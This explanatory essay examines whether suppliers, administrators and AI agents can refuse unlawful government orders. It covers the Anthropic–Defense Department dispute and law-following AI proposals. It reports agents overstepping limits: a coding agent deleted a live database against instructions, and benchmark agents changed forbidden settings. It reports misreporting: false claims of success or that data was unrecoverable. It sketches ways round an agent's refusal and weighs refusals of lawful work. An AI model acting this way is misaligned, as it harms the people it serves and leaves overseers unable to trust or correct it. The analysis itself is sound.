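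In September 2019, Seth Vargo learned that his former employer, Chef, was selling software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Chef's products relied on some open-source code that he had written and still controlled. Acting alone, he deleted it from the public sites that hosted it, which disrupted Chef's customers until the company restored the code from a copy. Chef's chief executive first defended the contract, then announced within days that the company would complete its contracts with the immigration agencies but not renew them.

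Vargo had considerable power for a few hours because many systems fetched his code automatically. The disruption also affected customers who had nothing to do with ICE, and there is no public sign that it interrupted ICE's work. Open-source licences let anyone copy the code, so he couldn't keep it from Chef for long, and his action succeeded mainly by embarrassing the company.

Microsoft could directly disable the cloud services it provided to the Israeli military. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees had been protesting against the company's work for Israel, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that a review had supported parts of the reporting and that the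 company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

This interrupted the service, because a cloud company can switch off a customer's account. But The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The customer was also foreign and could not threaten Microsoft with American law.

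Palantir's executives reject the idea that technology companies should act as a check on executive power. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, argued in 2019 that elected governments, not technology executives, should make policy. That year Palantir renewed its work for ICE despite a petition signed by more than 200 employees, and in 2025 it took on another contract to help the agency track people for deportation. Karp does set some limits, and had earlier said that Palantir would refuse to build a register of Muslims.

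### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to limit how the US government used the model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

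On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If they did not agree by 27 February, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

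President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products the next day. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Defense Department got six months to phase it out, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during that time. Anthropic had refused a contract term, and the government's response included an order to keep providing the service.

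Anthropic could not have blocked a military operation. It could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. A government lawyer nevertheless told a court in March that Anthropic might "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. That fear is slightly more plausible for future versions, because Anthropic would train them, but the department and its cloud providers test each version before using it.

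The armed forces kept using Claude during the dispute, mainly through Maven, which Palantir now runs. The Pentagon's deadline for removing it was about 1 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that moving the classified work would take longer. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report on 5 October that the department had stopped using the company's tools. According to a Korean news report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the removal ran late because Claude was built into several systems. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI expanded their work for the department while it was phasing out Anthropic's tools.

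Replacing Claude took about seven months, far longer than any official held out against DOGE. But the department had access to Claude throughout, so the seven months reflect how much it depended on the software, not anything Anthropic prevented. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hindered operations. Palantir had a commercial interest in saying so, since Maven was one of the systems that had to change.

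| Case | Who refused | Did the service stop? | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Employees, then executives | Google's part ended in 2019, and Maven continued | Palantir and other contractors |
| Chef and ICE, 2019 | A former employee, then the company | Chef's customers had a brief disruption, with no known effect on ICE | Nobody during the contract |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | The company, after press reports and staff protests | Some storage and AI services stopped | Reportedly Amazon |
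| Palantir and ICE, 2019 | Some employees, but not the company | No | Nobody |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department, 2026 | The company | Within days at some civilian agencies, after about seven months at the department | Google, OpenAI and xAI |

None of these companies stopped a government programme, and none was refusing an order that a court had found unlawful. A company refusing such an order might hold out longer or win more support. As with individual officials, refusals that stayed private are missing from the list.

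### Two courts on Anthropic's blacklisting

Anthropic challenged its blacklisting in two courts, under two supply chain laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising official views on AI. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the department to buy Claude.

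The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

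The Department of War could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, pointed out in May, but it used a rarely invoked security law instead. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

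If the September ruling stands, suppliers will have less reason to disclose the limits they set. A company that states a restriction in its contract could face the same penalty as one suspected of planning sabotage, while a company that says nothing and complies faces none.

### Who should set the limits

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department argued that it, "not a private company", must decide what its AI tools are safe to do. This argument has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a supplier's restrictions may reflect its owners' politics or its commercial interests. If Parliament cut all pensions by 5% and the company running Dunn's database refused to apply the new rate, the company would be overruling an elected legislature. The argument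 is strongest when a supplier would take years to replace, because its refusal is then effectively a veto.

Anthropic was in a weaker position than that. Competitors were ready to replace it, and it was open about its terms, under which the department had already been using Claude. The government and a supplier can each decline the other's terms. A standing limit that both sides know about is also easier to accept than case-by-case approval. A defence official testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. If so, a company executive could have ended up deciding about a particular operation. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage rules.

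Anthropic's two restrictions also rest on different kinds of argument. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which a manufacturer is well placed to judge. On surveillance, the company also argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but deciding what new law should say is Congress's job. A supplier's refusal can at best give Congress some time, and in this case three competitors were available. If each had independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of all three refusing would have been 12.5%. Seeing what happened to Anthropic might have lowered each competitor's chance of refusing to nearer 10%, which would make the chance of all three refusing 0.1%.

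Limits that an agency chooses for itself avoid much of the objection. Dunn's agency could write into its contract that the company will make no direct change to a pension record without a written order from the contracting officer, and will send a copy of each order to an outside auditor. The company would be enforcing the government's own rule, and its engineers would have a contractual reason to refuse a phone call from the director's aide. A later director could have the clause removed, but only if the contracting officer signed the change.

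## AI agents as system administrators

A contract clause can give a company's engineer grounds to refuse when the director's aide phones to request a change, but the clause only helps if a human engineer has to make it. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that carries out multi-step computer tasks with its own access rights, could make the change instead. If Margaret Dunn's agency gave an agent its database administrators' permissions, the director might not need a human technician to stop her pension. Agents in late 2026 still fail too many repairs to run such a system unattended. But changing a C to an S9 is much easier than those repairs, so administrators could lose the power to block such a change long before agents can do the rest of their work.

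### How an agent handles an operations task

An agent's model writes a command as text. Ordinary software runs the command under the agent's account and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. Suppose the program that prepares the agency's payment file stalls at 2 a.m. A cautious agency might set up its agent to work like this:

1. Monitoring software detects that payment records are piling up and sends the agent an alert.
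2. The agent reads the logs and settings, for which it has read permission. It finds that the program is waiting for a database connection, because someone has cut the maximum number of connections from 200 to 20.
3. The agent proposes raising the limit to 200 again, and gives its reasons and a command that would reverse the change.
4. An engineer on call reads the proposal and approves it. The software won't run the command without this approval.
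5. The software runs the command under an account that can change this setting and little else.
6. The agent checks that the backlog is shrinking and the payment file is complete, then closes the alert.

*SRE-Marathon* (2026) reports that most such agents handle only one stage of this work, such as finding the cause of a fault, but some cover everything from detection to repair. Amazon and Microsoft both offer agents for this work.

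An order to suspend Dunn could reach the agent as a request containing her pension number and the code S9. The agent would have no fault to diagnose and could verify the result by reading one row. An agency might also let its agent make routine changes without approval, and a suspension would look like one of them.

### Repairing live systems

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair three applications that researchers had broken in 20 different ways. Agents had an hour for each repair. To pass, an agent had to restore the service while users kept sending requests, and the repair had to last, leave protected data intact and stay within the permitted scope. The best configuration tested, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

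The agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of attempts they completed every step of the reference solution. But only 59% of those attempts passed. Some agents declared success before the system had recovered, and others kept making changes until they had undone their own repair. In 448 of the 1,948 failures, an agent changed a setting it was not allowed to change.

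An agent with a 64.3% success rate would have about a 1% chance of handling all of ten independent incidents correctly. A pensions agency would therefore still need people on call, but it would have good reason to let the agent try first, since an attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28 on average.

Human database administrators seem to be much more reliable. In DBA-Bench, a separate test on live databases cited by Fu and colleagues, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. The two tests used different faults, so they don't show that agents improved from 17.9% to 64.3%. Fu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which coding agents given vague instructions went beyond what they were allowed to do in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. A vague instruction from the director's aide to "sort out" the payments to his critics could therefore do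 more damage than intended.

These tests are a limited guide to government systems. Thirteen of the 20 Incident-Arena tasks used the same application, and all three applications were modern. They lacked the decades of undocumented exceptions that make old pension software hard to change, even with AI's help. An agent in a real workplace could also ask a colleague for help, which might improve its results.

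### What a 27-hour time horizon means

Progress has been faster on tests of software work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that rate continued for another year, the longest horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

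However, a model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an administrator for three days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks it used before the November update as self-contained, with answers a computer could check. The human times came mainly from skilled people who were new to the task, much like newly hired contractors. A veteran at Dunn's agency who knows which 300 widows' pensions need calculating by hand might finish the same job sooner, or notice that the job was a mistake. A 50% success rate would also be unacceptable for most work on a payment system.

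The November update added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where success depended on judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, for example, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could make the time horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, though the doubling time hardly changed.

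*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would make up a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly, so making up the gap could take much longer.

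AI agents could plausibly take over most routine administration within a few years, while a small human team handles unusual failures. In 2013, the National Security Agency expected to automate most of its administrators' work and struggled to do it, but it didn't have AI agents then.

### Databases deleted by coding agents

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding company. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

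That December, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times later reported that the agent had deleted and recreated the system's environment, which interrupted a cost-tracking service in one region for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the engineers' access settings rather than the AI, because the agent had broader permissions than intended. The company then required a colleague's review before anyone got access to live systems.

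Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's report are compatible, because the agent chose a destructive command and nobody had restricted its permissions to safer ones. Both companies responded with traditional controls. Replit separated the environments, and Amazon brought in a second person.

Two incidents can't show how often agents delete data, because nobody publishes how many tasks agents complete without trouble. People also delete data by accident. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database, and the company permanently lost about six hours of data. But reports of agents' mistakes could still help a dishonest director, who could order Dunn's suspension and then blame it on a software error.

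### What US agencies have deployed

Federal agencies have mostly announced agents that help staff with documents and cases. In November 2025 the IRS began using Salesforce's Agentforce in its legal, appeals and taxpayer advocate offices. Salesforce said the software would not make final decisions or pay out money. The next month the Food and Drug Administration offered its employees optional agents for multi-step work such as reviewing applications and planning inspections.

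Some people connected with DOGE had plans to use AI agents on a much larger scale. In spring 2025 a recruiter told potential colleagues that AI agents could free up at least 70,000 full-time federal employees. This claim was a sales pitch, and the departures of federal employees in 2025 had other causes.

There appears to be no public report of a federal agency letting an AI agent run a major payment database without human administrators. This is fairly weak evidence that no agency has done so, because the short descriptions in agencies' published inventories of AI uses rarely show what a tool's account can change. An inventory might list an "operations assistant" without specifying whether it can write to the payments table or only read it.

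The White House budget office told agencies in April 2025 to test high-impact AI before using it and to keep suitable human oversight. Its memo covers AI that significantly affects people's access to government benefits. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements by giving written reasons, so Dunn's director may need to persuade only one more official.

### Who becomes the insider

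Even an agency with no human administrators depends on the people who write its agent's instructions, grant its credentials, approve its actions and train the underlying model. The director could ask any of them for help:

| Who could help or refuse | What the director would want | How he could get round a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the agent's instructions | A line telling it to accept requests from his office | Have someone else edit the text |
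| System administrator who grants its credentials | Permission to change Dunn's record | Find another administrator with the same power |
| Person who approves its actions | Approval of the S9 | Name another approver or remove the step |
| Staff who train the model | A version that complies | Use a different model |

An AI agent's instructions may be a page of ordinary English, so an agency director wouldn't need a programmer to change them. If the instructions forbid the agent to suspend a pension without a caseworker's decision, the director could add "except at the request of the director's office", and every copy of the agent would follow the new rule. If the director sent the same rule to human administrators in a memo, each of them could still decide whether to obey.

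A system administrator asked to give an AI agent access is in much the same position as one whose director wants an account for a loyal newcomer. But an agent doesn't need a badge or a training course, so there are fewer formalities to delay its access.

An approver could be a pivotal insider if the software enforced the approval and nobody else could give it. But an approver who receives 500 proposals in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so the approval would not be much of a check. Dunn's S9 would be easy to miss among hundreds of legitimate suspensions, especially if the proposal contained only her pension number.

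The people who train the model are the furthest away and may never hear of Dunn. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that a model carries the values of its designers and of the staff who fine-tune it, and that many companies use poorly paid gig workers for this work. These people influence how the model responds to a whole class of orders before anyone gives one. Anthropic's limits on the Defense Department's use of Claude existed only in a contract, whereas a refusal trained into the model would have worked without the company seeing the request.

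An agent may also leave better evidence than an administrator who receives a spoken order. Orders to an agent are normally text, which the agency can store with the commands they produce. Those records might link the S9 to the director himself, which would give him a reason to control them too.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Some lawyers have responded to the argument that AI could let a ruler govern without willing officials by proposing AI agents that are willing to refuse orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should serve the people who instruct them only within the law. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so helps its boss. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal methods to carry out legal ones.

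Earlier proposals for law-abiding software usually involved translating a few rules into code. Current models can read statutes and court rulings directly, so O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow a broad set of laws, starting with the most important parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law. They would let agents take some legal risk when the law is unclear. They would also give agents legal duties but not the rights of a person.

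The case is strongest for government because suing or prosecuting officials is already difficult, and replacing them with AI could make it harder. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by forging a medical note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law that applies to a "person". If an AI agent running the prison did the same, he might have nobody to sue. Dunn could still ask a court to restore her pension, but could find it harder to get damages.

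O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore want the government to test agents before giving them sensitive roles. They also suggest that Congress could make official actions by untested agents void. Under such a rule, Dunn's lawyer could challenge the S9 by showing that the agency never tested its agent, without having to prove why the director wanted her pension stopped.

In August 2025 more than 40 scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about whether lawsuits could deter private companies from using lawless agents. Few disputed that the threat of liability would restrain AI agents in government less than it restrains government employees, because an AI agent doesn't fear prison or a ruined reputation.

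### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies already publish rules about how their models should respond to unlawful requests. O'Keefe and colleagues quote two examples. An early version of Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to train Claude, favoured responses less associated with illegal activity. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws.

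Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate, and that Claude should think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and the press can hold the power to account, and whether the action relies on secrecy.

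The constitution's absolute ban covers only attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Stopping one pension falls far below that threshold, so Claude would have to weigh Dunn's case using its general principles. These should weigh against the director's order because it breaks the law and punishes a critic, but Claude would need to know both facts to reach that conclusion.

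Anthropic wants Claude to object openly and decline to take part, which corresponds to blocking. For now, it also wants Claude to rule out almost all unauthorised whistleblowing, because it doesn't trust the model's judgement enough. Resigning would mean little for software that the agency can restart. If Claude replaced Dunn's administrator, the agency would lose an employee who might have reported the order to an inspector general. The caution is sensible, since an agent that contacted investigators whenever a request looked suspicious could expose many innocent people's records. An agency could give its agent an authorised channel to the inspector general, but the director would have little reason to set one up.

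In 2025, OpenAI added broad limits to its Model Spec that rule out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. Stopping a critic's pension might count as persecution, though OpenAI probably had larger abuses in mind. The Model Spec also ranks instructions, so a customer can't override OpenAI's most basic rules.

These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A government that buys a specialised model would need to ask which rules the company used to train it.

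### Tests of refusal

There seem to be few public tests of whether agents refuse unlawful orders from officials. In a related experiment, reported in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that several leading models were more likely than people to carry out blatantly dishonest instructions, for example to misreport dice rolls for money. General appeals to ethics had limited effect, and an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating worked best.

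The models date from 2024 or earlier, and dice rolls are very different from pensions, so current agents might do better in Dunn's case. But the finding about explicit bans resembles the one about American soldiers, who became more willing to disobey when researchers reminded them which law an order would break. The finding about bans suggests that an agency could get more protection by telling its agent to "never suspend a pension without a caseworker's decision" than by telling it to "act ethically". Dunn's main protection would then be the agent's instructions, which are also the easiest part for the director to change.

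A better test would give agents pairs of requests that differ only in whether the suspension is lawful. In one version, the file might contain a returned letter and a caseworker's decision that the pensioner's address is wrong, and in the other, a newspaper interview and a note from the director. Researchers could measure how often an agent refuses each, since an agent that refuses both has not shown that it can recognise an unlawful order.

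A lack of general legal skill is no longer the main obstacle. OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, while a 2022 model earned no higher than a B. But exam questions supply the relevant facts, and the director has strong reason to withhold them.

### When refusal fails or goes too far

The director could give the agent only Dunn's pension number and the code. A human administrator might recognise her name from the news or hear about the dispute over lunch, whereas an agent sees only what the agency lets it see. Requiring written grounds for every suspension would help, because someone would then have to record a false reason. Ordinary software could enforce that rule without an AI model.

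An official could also reword an order that an AI agent has refused and try again. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent refuses 90% of the time, that each new wording gives it an independent chance to comply, and that it doesn't remember earlier attempts. The chance that it complies at least once in 20 attempts is then 88%. A human administrator would remember the first request and grow more suspicious with each new one. The agency could give the agent a memory or alert a supervisor after a refusal, but both safeguards depend on who controls the settings.

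If every wording failed, the director could try a different model. Removing Claude took some civilian agencies days and the Defense Department about seven months. An agency that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could also retrain it to refuse less. Refusals trained into the model would therefore protect Dunn best if the law set a minimum standard for every agent in government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that the government should verify that agents will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. Such a test would add little protection if the director's own staff could waive it.

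An agent that refuses too readily causes a different problem. Suppose the agency makes 20,000 changes to payment status a day, and ten are unlawful. If its agent refuses 90% of the unlawful changes and 1% of the lawful ones, it will refuse nine unlawful changes and about 200 lawful ones, so roughly 96% of its refusals will be mistakes. Some will delay payments to people who have just reported a new address or bank. Staff will probably get used to overriding the agent, and they may override its refusal to suspend Dunn too.

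Legal disputes also rarely come with a list of right answers. The workshop's participants asked whether an agent should follow a law's literal wording or its purpose, and whether people really want perfect enforcement even of laws they support. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to AI. If the company that trains the agent settles these questions, its engineers will be interpreting the law for an elected government. The company has a better claim to do this if the agent follows the law than if it follows the company's own values, because legislatures made the law and courts can correct an interpretation of it. But Dunn's agency and its critics might reasonably disagree about a new suspension rule, and a software supplier has no special right to decide between them.

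An agent's refusal would be easier to justify if the agent only declined to make the change itself and left an authorised person free to make it. The director would then have to find someone to approve and enter the S9 under their own name, and that person could refuse or report him. An agent that blocked everyone would have much more power, and a mistake by the agent could leave the agency unable to carry out a lawful order, much as Terry Childs left San Francisco unable to change its own network. But the safer arrangement requires the agency to keep at least a few people who understand the database and have permission to change it.
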